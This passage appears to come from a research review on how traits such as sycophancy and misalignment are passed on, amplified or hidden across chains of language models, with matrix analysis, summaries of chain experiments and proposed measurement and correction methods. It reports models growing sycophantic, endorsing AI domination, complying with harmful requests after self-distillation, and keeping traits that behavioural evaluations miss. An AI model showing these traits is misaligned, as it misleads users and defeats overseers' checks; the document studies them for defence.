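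*Illusions of Criticality* (Troude, Lera and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting false alarms pseudo-bifurcations. These are temporary episodes that resemble the approach to a tipping point (a bifurcation) but come from non-normal growth, with no change in the eigenvalues. In the paper's basic model, one variable feeds a second with strength κ, and the second feeds the first with strength 1/κ. Both decay at rate α, and the eigenvalues are −α + 1 and −α − 1 whatever the value of κ.

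When noise pushes the first variable away from zero, the second moves far from zero and then returns. These bursts appear once κ exceeds α + √(α² − 1), which is 2 when α is 1.25. At that α, raising κ from 1 to 10 multiplies the variance of the second variable by 33. For large κ, both its variance and how long it stays correlated with itself grow as κ².

Troude and colleagues then simulated four standard types of bifurcation and a non-normal system whose eigenvalues stayed fixed while κ rose. Over rolling windows of 30 time units, the estimated eigenvalue approached zero and the variance rose in all five systems. Because they had chosen how κ rose so that the theoretical variances would match, the simulation shows that a bifurcation and a rise in κ can look alike, but doesn't show how often this happens.

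They also analysed brain recordings from one epileptic patient. Across six seizures, the estimated κ was higher on average during the seizure than before it. In the seizure they examined most closely, κ rose at the onset, and activity in the estimated upstream direction preceded the overall signal by about 0.1 seconds. This fits their account, but one patient is weak evidence, and a rise at the onset gives no advance warning.

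*Critical-like growth in non-critical transitions* (2026) extends the concern to epidemic models, which it describes as strongly non-normal because susceptible and infected people affect each other's numbers asymmetrically. Warning signs may still be useful where no reliable model of a system exists. In *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues study them in feedback systems such as aircraft and robots, where gradual damage can weaken control unnoticed and invalidate the models engineers use to set safe limits.

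### Reading the variance of a chain

Suppose that the long-run variance of sycophancy doubles in the worked example. At least three changes could explain it:

| Change | Variance of sycophancy | Correlation between successive generations | Spectral radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 0.983 | 0.90 |
| Variance of fresh errors doubles | 190 | 0.983 | 0.90 |
| Coupling rises from 1 to 1.43 | about 190 | 0.986 | 0.90 |
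| Persistence of sycophancy rises from 0.9 to 0.943 | about 190 | 0.991 | 0.943 |

Only the last change brings an eigenvalue closer to one. Also measuring judging bias would help identify larger errors, because they would double its variance too. But the bias has the same variance in the last two cases, so measuring it wouldn't distinguish stronger coupling from slower decay.

The correlations differ only slightly in those cases. By the usual formula for a one-trait series, reliably distinguishing 0.983 from 0.991 would take roughly 2,000 generations. With ten models, an evaluator could not even estimate the variance well, because successive models are so alike that they provide few independent observations. Even without any of these changes, a chain that started near the reference point would show rising variance.

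Rising variance across model generations is therefore weak evidence of imminent instability, but it isn't always harmless. A coupling of 1.43 doesn't change the eigenvalues, but it lowers the constant feedback needed to destabilise the map from 0.02 to 0.014. The bursts can also do lasting damage if they carry the chain beyond the region where correction works. *Phase Transitions Without Instability* (2025) describes systems with two stable states in which non-normal growth makes noise much more likely to push the system from one to the other, even though both remain stable.

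## What do experiments on chains of language models show?

The entries of a transmission map have to come from experiments. A few research groups have built chains of language models, mostly in 2026, and tracked how a planted trait changed from one generation to the next. Other groups trained a single successor and measured how a change in one trait affected another. None of these experiments was designed to test for non-normality, so they provide only indirect evidence about it.

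### Seven traits and three training methods

Roe and colleagues ran the broadest set of chain experiments. They planted seven traits: a mystical and effusive tone they call bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, and a tendency to give risky financial advice, which represented misalignment. GPT-4o-mini rated the strength of the planted trait in each model's answers to 12 questions on a scale from 1 to 100. They counted a run as amplification if the score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points higher than the first model's.

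In the first method, each model imitated its predecessor's answers to questions about everyday dilemmas. Each round of training usually began with a restart from the same original model, so only the answers carried the trait forward. Traits mostly persisted or decayed. With enough examples, bliss stayed level for 20 rounds. Growth was less common and was sensitive to small changes in the setup. Superstitious optimism grew in some runs when the first model had trained on 24 examples of it, but with 26 examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth round.

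The second method used free-form documents instead of answers, to imitate what happens when text written by models ends up in later training data. Of 270 trials, 12 showed amplification. In the clearest cases, a trait grew when each model trained on 30 documents but held steady or decayed with 50.

Amplified models usually became less coherent. One that became extremely optimistic mostly repeated lucky emojis. Sycophantic models were a worrying exception, because they still wrote fluently while praising plans such as replacing surgery with essential oils.

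Roe and colleagues then repeated the amplified imitation runs with new random seeds. When they reused the original first model, 43 of 170 repeats amplified again. When they retrained the first model as well, only 1 of 170 did. They attribute much of this difference to how abruptly the traits appeared. The hopelessness score passed 5 with 14 training examples, 40 with 16 and 80 with 18, so a retrained first model often had hardly any of the trait to pass on, and a straight-line map describes such a sudden change poorly.

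The third method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. Without restarts, the planted trait grew across a wide range of settings, and in some runs it reached its maximum. Bliss and superstitious optimism grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little. Most models stayed coherent by the judge's score, although in some runs their sentences became much shorter.

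This growth almost disappeared with restarts. It remained only when Roe and colleagues combined a large dataset with a learning rate that did not decline during training, and even then the trait stopped growing after the second round. Training without restarts was not enough to cause growth, since a model that kept training on its own documents showed no significant amplification.

The growth under DPO could be transient if the training that planted the trait also planted another. If no trait suppresses another, a trait planted on its own in a stable linear chain can never return to its starting level, so growth above that level means that the chain is unstable, at least until the trait saturates. But suppose that, in the worked example, training a model to be sycophantic also gives it a judging bias, so that the chain starts with one unit of each. Sycophancy rises from 1 to 1.9, 2.5 and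 2.9, reaches 3.2 by generation 6, and then declines. An experimenter who stopped at generation 6 would see the same kind of rise as in an unstable chain.

The 15-point criterion cannot distinguish these cases because it uses the highest score from the fourth round onwards, whether or not the score later falls. It would also miss a trait that peaked in the second round and had returned to its starting level by the fourth.

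### An owl preference over ten generations

In Zhao and Zhong's experiment, students picked up colour preferences from lists of numbers. Alex Cloud and colleagues had named this effect subliminal learning and demonstrated it with a preference for owls. The effect mostly requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues proved that, from a shared starting point, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data cannot make the student worse on the teacher's training objective.

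The mechanism is easier to see in a small image classifier. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) trained a student to match three meaningless extra outputs of a teacher that could recognise handwritten digits. The student's training inputs were only random noise, yet it classified 55% of real digits correctly, where guessing gives about 10%. On average, the direction of its training was almost perpendicular to the direction that would improve digit recognition, with a cosine of 0.0075. But the cosine was positive on 78% of steps, and the small effects added up. When Kitkana and Arora removed this alignment, accuracy fell to 10%.

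In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo and colleagues extended the owl experiment to a chain of models. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 answers that praised owls, then had it continue 30,000 number sequences. A filter removed every output that contained anything except digits, spaces and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining outputs, had it write its own number sequences, and repeated the process for ten generations. They did this with three first models, two of which they chose because more of their output passed the filter.

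The researchers measured the preference for owls in two ways. They calculated the share of answers that mentioned owls when the model had to choose an animal. They also used a probe of the model's internal activations to measure how far it had moved from the original in the direction in which the first models of the other two chains had moved.

| | First model | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
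| Answers that mention owls | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
| Probe score, relative to the first model | 1 | 0.75 | 0.575 |

The original model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers, so a preference that only the first model in the chain had learned directly was still visible ten generations later.

The two measures gave opposite results when Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, a short default instruction that had been present throughout training. No generation-10 model mentioned owls in any of its 60 answers, but the probe was positive on all 20 questions in every chain. To check that the probe was detecting something real, they added each generation-10 model's internal shift to the activations of the original model, again without the system prompt. The original model then mentioned owls in 19% of its answers. It never mentioned them when the shift came from a control chain with no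 planted preference.

An evaluator who looked only at answers could therefore score a deviation as zero while it was still present inside the model. It is unknown whether the deviation would also pass to a successor under those conditions, because every model in the chains wrote its numbers with the system prompt in place.

Two models with identical scores on a planted trait can have very different successors. Vo and colleagues trained eight first models that differed only in random seed, and all eight mentioned owls in every answer. Yet the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, and the model with the lowest share left only 444 usable examples. Cutting another chain's data to that size reduced its first successor's owl mentions from 37% to 4%. A map with only the planted trait as a coordinate would leave out this difference in the amount of usable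 data.

### What the retention rate can reveal

Vo and colleagues also calculated the share of the probe score that each generation retained. The geometric mean rose from 0.955 per generation between generations 1 and 5 to 0.985 between generations 5 and 10. Would a normal map produce this rise?

Suppose that A is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. Let d be the starting deviation, scaled to length 1, and suppose that we measure each later deviation along d. The reading in generation k is

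m(k) = dᵀAᵏd = w₁λ₁ᵏ + w₂λ₂ᵏ + ...

where the λs are the eigenvalues and each w is the squared length of the part of d along the matching eigenvector. The retention rate from generation k to k + 1 is

m(k+1)/m(k) = (w₁λ₁ᵏ⁺¹ + w₂λ₂ᵏ⁺¹ + ...) / (w₁λ₁ᵏ + w₂λ₂ᵏ + ...).

This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, in which each λᵢ has weight wᵢλᵢᵏ. As k grows, weight shifts from the parts that decay quickly to those that decay slowly, so the average can only rise or stay the same. In the symmetric example with rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7), a chain that starts with sycophancy alone retains 0.70 of it in the first generation. The next three generations retain 0.76, 0.81 and 0.84 of the previous generation's sycophancy, approaching 0.9.

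The probe results fit this pattern, since two parts that decay independently are enough to reproduce them. Suppose that 0.622 of the score in generation 1 belongs to a part that retains 99.1% of its value per generation, and 0.124 to a part that retains 64%. The total is then 0.589 in generation 8, 0.582 in generation 9 and 0.576 in generation 10. Vo and colleagues measured 0.587, 0.583 and 0.575. The chains therefore provide no evidence of non-normality.

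The experiments also provide little evidence against temporary growth. In the worked example, each trait has a constant retention rate when planted alone, so it passes the test even though the map is non-normal.

A falling retention rate would be more informative, but would not prove that a map is non-normal. In the map with rows (0.9, 0.3) and (−0.3, 0.9), the second trait increases the first and the first suppresses the second. This map is normal because it only rotates and shrinks deviations, yet the first trait's retention rate falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and then to 0.68. A fall would rule out a fixed symmetric map without negative eigenvalues, but not every normal map.

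The test also assumes that the reading is proportional to the deviation. Owl mentions probably aren't proportional to it, since a model names only one favourite animal and a weak preference may never appear in its answers. The retention rate for owl mentions also rose, from 0.86 to 0.93, but these figures are noisy because there were only 60 answers per model. The assumption that the probe's reading follows the starting direction is only roughly true, since Vo and colleagues took the direction from other chains. The cosine between that direction and the chain's own was between 0.92 and 0.975.

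Ten generations are also too few to show how the decay ends. Vo and colleagues fitted a power law, in which the probe score is proportional to k^(−0.11). Its curve is almost identical to that of the two-part model above over the generations observed so far, but it predicts a score of 0.45 in generation 100, whereas the two-part model predicts 0.25.

### A linear account of both experiments

A first-order calculation explains why imitation led to decay and continued preference training led to growth. Let x now be the difference between a model's parameters and those of the original model. Let F be the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much small changes in the parameters alter the model's output probabilities. F is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues.

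When a model trains for one small step on the outputs of another model, its parameters move on average by hF times the gap between the two, where h is the size of the step. Preference training moves it towards the model that wrote the preferred answers and away from the one that wrote the rejected answers. The result depends on where training starts:

| Training | Starting point | Next model's deviation | Result in the experiments |
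|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Original model | hFx | Mostly decay or persistence |
| Imitation | Previous model | x | No significant growth with documents |
| Preference | Original model | hFx | Almost no growth |
| Preference | Previous model | x + hFx | Reliable growth |

In the second row, the model already matches the source of its training data, so on average training doesn't change it. In the last row, the model keeps its whole deviation and adds more in proportion to it. The matrix I + hF has no eigenvalue below one, so a deviation grows until the linear approximation fails.

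More training affects the two restarted methods differently. With many small steps of imitation, the new model approaches its predecessor but does not overshoot it. In this approximation, the pull towards one model and the push away from the other under preference training don't weaken as the new model moves, so with enough steps it can end up further from the original than its predecessor. This may be why Roe and colleagues saw growth after restarts only with a large dataset and a constant learning rate.

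Roe and colleagues also tried taking the rejected answers from the model two rounds back instead of from the original model. In the linear calculation, this makes each increase hF times the previous one. If the eigenvalues of hF are below one, the trait should rise and level off. They again found reliable amplification, which is consistent with either a plateau or unlimited growth if the runs are short.

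The calculation leaves out sampling noise, which is large when a model trains on only 30 examples. It assumes plain gradient steps and the same prompts in every round. It also doesn't explain why hopelessness sometimes grew under imitation without restarts, which happened in 16 of 30 repeats that reused the original first model.

All four matrices in the table are symmetric, so if they describe the training correctly, the distance between two models' parameters cannot grow temporarily in a stable chain. Trait deviations can still grow while parameter errors shrink, as in the earlier two-parameter example. To find out whether this happens in a language model, researchers would need to measure several traits in every generation, including some that nobody planted.

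### Growth in traits that nobody planted

Vo and colleagues found a small hint of such a change. Among 360 answers from generations 5 and 10, 12 expressed a preference for another species instead of the owl. None of the 960 comparison answers did, including those from the original model, the first models and generation 1. Twelve answers are too few to show a trend, but the owl measure did not detect them.

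*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports a much larger change from self-distillation, in which a model learns to answer as it would if its prompt contained some extra text. The experiment used harmless extra text, such as the single word "Excellent", and trained on 20 harmful requests that the model initially refused or answered safely. Each updated model became the teacher for the next round, without restarts. On a separate benchmark, compliance with harmful requests rose from 31% to as much as 97% in one model and from 26% to as much as 94% in another. When the extra text told the model not to help, compliance fell or stayed about the same.

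Nobody had planted a willingness to help with harmful requests, but that doesn't mean the growth was transient or even inherited. The extra text influenced every round, so the deviation may have built up from a constant influence, like the reviewer bias considered earlier. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also reported the stage of training at which harmful compliance was highest, which doesn't show whether it later declined.

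Chains can contain other constant pushes that are easy to overlook. In *Break Step* (2026), using the same random seed to sample text in every generation caused models trained on their own output to change quickly. With independent seeds, five of the eight models drifted only slowly. The effect of repeated sampling noise can therefore be mistaken for growth that the models pass on to each other.

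The clearest rise and fall in a chain was in a property of language rather than in values. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained models on their own text for ten generations, starting each generation from the same base model. They measured compositionality, the extent to which sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. It rose to 0.47 by generation 3 and fell to 0.31 by generation 10. When the chain started from artificially regular text, compositionality rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33.

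If each generation's score depended only on the previous score, and a higher score always led to a higher next score, then a score that had begun to rise could never fall. The reversal therefore suggests that the chain passes on something else that affects compositionality. Guo and colleagues attribute the reversal to two pressures known from studies of how human languages evolve. Learning from limited examples favours regular structure at first, but without any need to communicate, the language eventually degenerates. In support of this, compositionality lasted only when they kept the most informative 70% of the text, and not when they kept a random 70%.

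A map with a hidden variable can still be normal, however. In the symmetric two-trait example, overconfidence also rose before falling, but it never exceeded 0.30 of the initial sycophancy. Under any stable normal map, an unplanted trait stays smaller than the initial planted deviation. Evidence of a non-normal map would therefore be an unplanted trait that rises above the planted trait's initial size and later declines, with both measured on a scale justified in advance. No published experiment on a chain of language models has shown this for values.

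Theories of longer training loops do not fill the gap. Falahati and colleagues presented one at the AAAI conference in 2026, about models that repeatedly train on curated output. According to Vo and colleagues, its demonstration concerned the length of responses, a single surface property.

### How one trait affects another in a single step

There is much more evidence that changing one trait changes others within a single round of training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also endorsed misogyny, extremist politics and domination by AI. They called this emergent misalignment. Later researchers produced it in models of several families and sizes, and with other narrow datasets, such as bad medical or financial advice.

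This is a strong coupling, but nearly all of these experiments test only whether a narrow fault leads to a broad one. Learning whether the coupling is one-way would also require starting with a broadly misaligned model and measuring how much insecure code its successor writes. The experiments also begin with training data that people deliberately made harmful, whereas in a chain the successor receives only what its predecessor passes on.

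The size of the coupling may be fairly regular. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compared how often a trait appeared inside and outside the subject area of its training data. After a transformation that stretches percentages near 0 and 100, the two rates lay close to a straight line, which was the same for different sizes of Qwen and Llama models. Changing the learning rate or the length of training moved a model along the line. For unsafe behaviour, training only the later layers gave a shallower line, meaning that the behaviour spread less to other subjects. If couplings between generations are similarly regular, an estimate from one model might be useful for another, but a change in training method could still alter the couplings.

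In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which make it easier to measure many traits at once. To find the vector for sycophancy, for example, they prompted a model to give sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers and subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. How far a model moves along a trait's vector during training measures how much that trait has changed. With one vector per trait, an experimenter could plant each trait in turn and record how all of them shift.

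Many studies do not measure how each trait in a model affects every trait in its successor. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained separately to be evil, sycophantic or prone to fabrication. Each trait carried over from its training subject to others, such as health, careers and car maintenance. These results are evidence about how widely one trait spreads, but they do not establish how much a sycophantic model's successor fabricates compared with how sycophantic a fabricating model's successor becomes.

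### Measurements in both directions

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring a transmission matrix. They divided misaligned behaviour into 12 settings, combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They made a teacher misaligned in one setting, trained an initially aligned student on harmless prompts under that teacher's supervision, and tested the student in all 12.

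The results for Qwen3-14B include a complete grid for four settings. Each row is a teacher, and each column gives the share of the student's answers that were coherent but misaligned in one setting.

| Teacher made misaligned in | Medical tutoring | Medical advice | Finance tutoring | Sports summarising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 74.8% | 45.2% | 25.8% |
| Medical advice | 44.2% | 87.5% | 28.0% | 4.5% |
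| Finance tutoring | 53.0% | 56.8% | 61.3% | 42.0% |
| Sports summarising | 8.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% | 24.5% |

The grid is not symmetric. A teacher trained to misbehave in medical tutoring produced a student with 25.8% misalignment in sports summaries, while the figure from sports summaries to medical tutoring was 8.5%. That student was more misaligned in medical advice than in medical tutoring. Zhao and Zhong's matrix of favourite colours was also asymmetric.

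Some of this may come from the measurement scale. A request for advice leaves more room for a harmful answer than a request for a summary, so the same fault may produce a higher percentage of harmful answers. Changing the units of one setting can make any single pair of positive couplings equal. With three settings, changing units can make all three pairs equal only if the product of the couplings around the loop is the same in both directions.

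For medical tutoring, medical advice and finance tutoring, the product is nearly the same in both directions around the loop. Going from medical tutoring to medical advice to finance tutoring and back gives 0.748 × 0.280 × 0.530 = 0.111, and the reverse gives 0.452 × 0.568 × 0.442 = 0.113. If sports summarising replaces finance tutoring, the products are about 0.003 and 0.025. No change of units can remove that ninefold difference, but it depends heavily on the two smallest percentages, which may partly reflect the original model's own rate of bad answers.

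The grid still doesn't isolate how a teacher's misalignment in one setting affects its student in another. The teachers were already misaligned in several settings, because the effects of their own training had spread beyond the intended one. A student's misaligned sports summaries may therefore come from its teacher's misaligned sports summaries rather than from a link between tutoring and summarising. The settings are also 12 contexts for one broad trait, and they don't include anything like the bias with which a model judges its successor's answers.

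Average misalignment also fell in the one generation that Askin and colleagues tested. For Qwen3-14B, it fell from 49.8% in the teachers to 27.1% in students that imitated the teachers' text after a filter had removed bad answers, and to about 39% in students that learned from the teachers' probabilities instead. The results for Llama and OLMo models were similar. This is evidence against immediate growth from these starting points, but the worked examples showed that growth can be delayed and depends on the starting mixture.

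The training data mainly affected how much misalignment passed to the student. In one set of tests, students that imitated answers to mathematics problems showed 25.6% misalignment, compared with 57.6% for those that imitated answers to general requests. When a different model wrote the answers but the same teacher supervised the student, the pattern across settings stayed much the same. If chains behave similarly, a new dataset might mostly scale the map from each model's deviations to the next model's, while a new teacher would change the mixture of faults that enters it.

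No study has estimated a full transmission matrix for the values of language models, or followed several traits through a chain after planting each one separately. Askin and colleagues' results could supply a rough matrix for a single step. For the Llama and OLMo models, they published 12 × 12 grids of misalignment in both the teachers and the students. If the linear rule holds, the student grid is the product of the transmission matrix and the teacher grid, so one could solve for the matrix by inverting the teacher grid. But the teachers are misaligned in many of the same settings, so their rows are similar, and the inversion could greatly magnify small errors. Each percentage has a sampling error of up to 2.5 points.

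## How could the growth be detected and limited?

Developers need the entries of a chain's transmission map, A, to find out whether the chain can amplify deviations. The most direct method is to seed one trait at a time and measure the corresponding column of A.

### Measuring the map column by column

1. Start from a baseline model close to the intended values and plant a deviation in one trait, for example by training a copy on sycophantic answers.
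2. Use the seeded model to train a successor, with the same method that the chain will use. Train another successor from the baseline.
3. Score both successors on every trait. The differences, divided by the size of the seed, form one column of A.
4. Do the same for each of the other traits.

Seeding a deviation in one trait usually changes other traits too, an effect that *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) calls spillover. Developers should therefore score the seeded models as well as their successors. If the columns of X are the deviations of the seeded models and the columns of Y are those of their successors, then A = YX⁻¹, the same kind of inversion that Askin and colleagues' grids would need. The inversion is reliable as long as each seeded model deviates mostly in the trait that was seeded.

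Knowing how trait i affects trait j is little help in estimating the matrix entry for j's effect on i. In the same paper, the correlation between the two effects was 0.56 for models trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, but only 0.18 for models trained to imitate example answers. To learn which traits increase sycophancy, developers therefore have to seed the other traits and measure sycophancy. The best predictor of spillover was its pattern in other models trained with the same method and data, so measurements on a small model could at least suggest which effects to check in a larger one.

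Along with the eigenvalues of the finished matrix, developers should report its largest singular value, the maximum of ‖Aᵏ‖ over the planned length of the chain, and the starting mixture that reaches that maximum.

Testing ten traits requires eleven conditions, including the baseline. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the random seed used to generate training data matters much more than the seed used in training, so every repeat needs new data. With six repeats and 10,000 examples per dataset, as in that paper, the experiment requires 66 successors and 660,000 examples. Retraining the seeded models for each repeat adds 60 training runs, bringing the total to 126 models. If evaluators grade 200 answers per trait for each model, they will grade 252,000 answers.

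This is practical for small models. The repeat tests by Roe and colleagues alone included 340 chains. For a frontier developer, however, each successor could require a full post-training run, and substitutes that use less compute may have a different map. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the transfer of traits through unrelated data to LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. Zhao and Zhong found that similar traits rise together early in training and separate later, so short runs could exaggerate the couplings between them.

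### Errors in the estimate

Sampling noise inflates the largest singular value, because the calculation selects the mixture of traits with the largest measured growth. Suppose that ten traits each keep 0.8 of their deviation per generation and have no effect on one another, so the true value is 0.8. If each measured entry has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate is about 1.2, and developers would report growth even though the chain removes a fifth of every deviation per generation. Averaging six repeats reduces the error to 0.04 and the estimate to about 0.96.

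For a fairer test, developers can split the repeats in half. They can use one half to find the worst starting direction v and the direction u it turns into, then compute uᵀAv, taking the matrix A from the other half. On average this number cannot exceed the true largest singular value, so a value well above one is evidence of growth. They can then plant the mixture v in a model and train a successor from it.

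Larger seeds reduce the error in the estimated map. If a successor's score varies by 4 points from run to run, the error in each entry is 0.4 with a seed of 10 points and 0.1 with a seed of 40 points. But a large seed may lie outside the region where the map is linear. In the earlier example, each model added 0.02 times the square of its sycophancy to the next model's judging bias. A seed of half a unit would give an estimated feedback of 0.01 per unit, while a seed of two units would give 0.04, which is enough to give the estimated map an eigenvalue above one even though small deviations die out.

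Developers should therefore use at least two seed sizes and check that the columns agree. They also have to measure the strength of the seeds they planted, because a few extra training examples abruptly changed the strength of Roe and colleagues' seeds.

Evaluators can miss the growth if their list of traits is incomplete. Suppose they leave out the second trait in the sequence of three where the third feeds the second and the second feeds the first. Over one generation, the third trait has no visible effect on the first, so the estimated matrix has 0.8 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. This matrix predicts steady decay, but the first trait actually reaches 7.5. Training a second successor would expose the omission, because one unit of the third trait produces one unit of the first in generation 2, where the squared matrix predicts none.

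Behavioural scores can also miss traits that are on the list, as happened with the silent owl preference in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. Judging bias may appear only when a model ranks answers, so evaluators need to test each model in every role it will have in the chain. Internal measurements, such as the probe in that study, could help and might reveal a shift in a trait that nobody listed.

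### Fitting a map to models that already exist

Regression on an existing chain takes much less compute, since it requires no new training. Dynamic mode decomposition, which *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2013) traces to fluid mechanics, finds the matrix A that best turns each observed state into the next. For a chain, the deviations of generations 0 to m − 1 would form the columns of a matrix X, and those of generations 1 to m would form the columns of a matrix Y. The method chooses A to make AX as close to Y as possible.

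With n traits, the matrix A has n² unknown entries, and each step from one generation to the next gives only n equations. For ten traits, a chain of six models gives 50 equations for 100 unknowns. Infinitely many matrices then fit the data exactly, and they can have very different norms. Even without noise, developers would need at least eleven generations to determine A.

A perfect fit to a short chain is not evidence that the matrix is right. *Recursive dynamic mode decomposition of a transient cylinder wake* (2015) shows why by using the observed states as coordinates. In those coordinates, every column of the fitted matrix except the last shifts one state to the next. Only the last column, which expresses the final state in terms of the earlier ones, depends on the measurements.

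Observing a chain for more generations may add little information. In the worked example, a chain that starts with sycophancy alone never develops any judging bias, so no number of generations would reveal the coupling. A chain that starts with judging bias does reveal it, but the deviations in successive generations soon point in almost the same direction. The deviations at generations 10 and 11 differ in direction by less than half a degree, so a little noise would hide the difference.

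Keeping only a few combined patterns reduces the number of unknowns but may discard the growth. *Data-driven transient growth analysis* (Wang and Mao, 2025) reports tests on a simplified flow equation in which dynamic mode decomposition underestimated the largest growth with too few patterns and could exaggerate it with too many, because some of them were spurious.

Their alternative resembles the column-by-column experiment. They start from a set of chosen disturbances, follow each one to the time of interest and compute the largest singular value of the resulting map. For the simplified equation, which has 220 coordinates, eight starting disturbances were enough. For flow over a step, which has more than 50,000 coordinates, 4,500 well-chosen disturbances brought the error below 1%, whereas more than 9,000 disturbances derived from random noise left an error of around 10%.

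Wang and Mao also measure each time horizon directly instead of multiplying a short-term map by itself. Developers could do the same for a chain by following every seed for six generations. This takes 396 successors instead of 66, but it avoids compounding the errors in A. If developers overestimate every entry of A by 5%, they overestimate ‖A⁶‖ by 34%.

Regression also has a problem when developers change their methods between generations. The standard method assumes that the underlying rule stays the same, as *Dynamic mode decomposition for detecting oscillatory transient activity* (2025) points out. If every generation has a different map, the chain supplies only one observation of each map.

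### Finding the coupling most worth cutting

Once developers have a matrix A, they can use sensitivity analysis to find which entry to change. Verdy and Caswell give the derivatives needed for this. Over one generation, raising the entry in row i and column j by a small amount changes ‖A‖ by that amount times uᵢvⱼ, where v is the fastest-growing starting deviation and u is the direction it turns into.

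The same entry acts once in each of the k generations. Its effect in each generation is the amount of trait j just before the step multiplied by how much one extra unit of trait i just after the step would add to the final size. The total sensitivity is the sum of these k products.

We can see why this is useful by adding a third trait to the worked example. This trait, topic bias, is a tendency to choose training questions that invite flattery. Each unit of topic bias adds 1.2 units of sycophancy, more than a unit of judging bias does, but only 0.3 of the topic bias survives each generation. The largest growth factor is now 2.95, in generation 5.

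| Coupling into sycophancy | Strength | Effect of a 10% cut on growth over one generation | Effect over five generations | Peak growth if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From judging bias | 1.0 | −3.2% | −7.9% | 1.65 |
| From topic bias | 1.2 | −3.9% | −1.6% | 2.76 |

Over five generations, the coupling from judging bias to sycophancy matters about five times as much as the larger coupling, because judging bias lasts longer and keeps adding sycophancy. Someone who analyzed only one generation would choose to cut the larger coupling, which barely lowers the peak.

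Growth can be most sensitive to entries of A that are currently zero. In the original two-trait example, raising the feedback from sycophancy to judging bias from 0 to 0.01 increases ‖A⁶‖ by about 0.14, while adding 0.01 to the existing coupling increases it by about 0.03. Preventing a new feedback may therefore limit growth more than weakening a known coupling.

Developers control training settings, not individual matrix entries, and one setting may affect many entries. Verdy and Caswell account for this by adding up the effects on all the entries. In their model of a marine food web with eight plankton groups, a 10% rise in the efficiency with which predators turn food into growth would raise reactivity by more than 20% and the peak by more than 70%. In a chain of AI models, the learning rate could likewise affect many entries.

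### Pulling back, decoupling and stopping

Developers could limit the growth by pulling each successor a fraction α of the way back towards a fixed reference model. If the reference has exactly the intended values, this multiplies the map by 1 − α. All growth stops once (1 − α) × 1.49 is at most one, so α must be at least about 0.33, even though no pull would seem necessary from the eigenvalues alone.

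Reducing the coupling from 1 to 0.26 also prevents all growth. The table compares these remedies with weaker versions. Its last column is for the case where each generation adds one unit of judging bias after any pull.

| Remedy | Largest growth factor | Generation of the peak | Long-run sycophancy under the constant bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.76 | 6 | 50 |
| Pull of 0.1 | 1.71 | 3 | 17 |
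| Pull of 0.2 | 1.26 | 2 | 7.9 |
| Pull of 0.33 | no growth | none | 3.6 |
| Coupling of 0.5 | 1.47 | 5 | 25 |
| Coupling of 0.26 | no growth | none | 13 |

Even a weak pull has a large effect because it acts in every generation. Pulling back also works better against constant errors than reducing the coupling does, because it makes both traits decay faster. Reducing the coupling doesn't change the decay rates, but it interferes much less with the rest of what a model inherits.

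If developers correct only the visible trait, sycophancy, and leave judging bias alone, they need a stronger pull, about 0.47, to prevent all growth.

Stopping the chain after six generations would be a poor remedy here because the final model would be the worst one. A developer who runs a chain until sycophancy has clearly stopped rising would stop near the peak. Stopping after one generation limits the growth to a factor of 1.49, while continuing to generation 22 brings every deviation below its starting size. The better choice depends on whether anyone uses the models in between.

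Developers could weaken a coupling by having a separately trained judge rank the answers, or by removing suspicious examples from the training data. Filters may not be enough. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), models passed on a preference for an animal through paraphrases of other text, despite aggressive content filtering. Transmission was strong for only two of the five preferences, weak for two and not significant for one. A filter might therefore block one coupling and miss another, so developers would have to measure the map again after adding the filter.

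### Restarts and outside anchors

In the worked example, the coupling works through rankings, so it could survive a restart. If restarting halves the persistence of both traits, to 0.45 and 0.4, and leaves the coupling at 1, some deviations still grow, but by at most 16% and only in the first generation.

In Roe and colleagues' experiments, restarts nearly eliminated growth under preference training, but they require developers to repeat the training that earlier generations had already received. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting how many consecutive rounds of preference training build on the same weights. They also propose testing whether adding rounds of imitation on a fixed, curated dataset would help.

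Such a dataset is a data anchor. Bertrand and colleagues' theory gives a rough idea of how much data it would need. If the best model matches the real data perfectly, their formula implies that each round of retraining multiplies a small error by the share of synthetic data in the mixture, so the pull α equals the share of real data. If real data weakened the whole map of the worked example in the same way, a pull of 0.33 would require one real example for every two synthetic ones.

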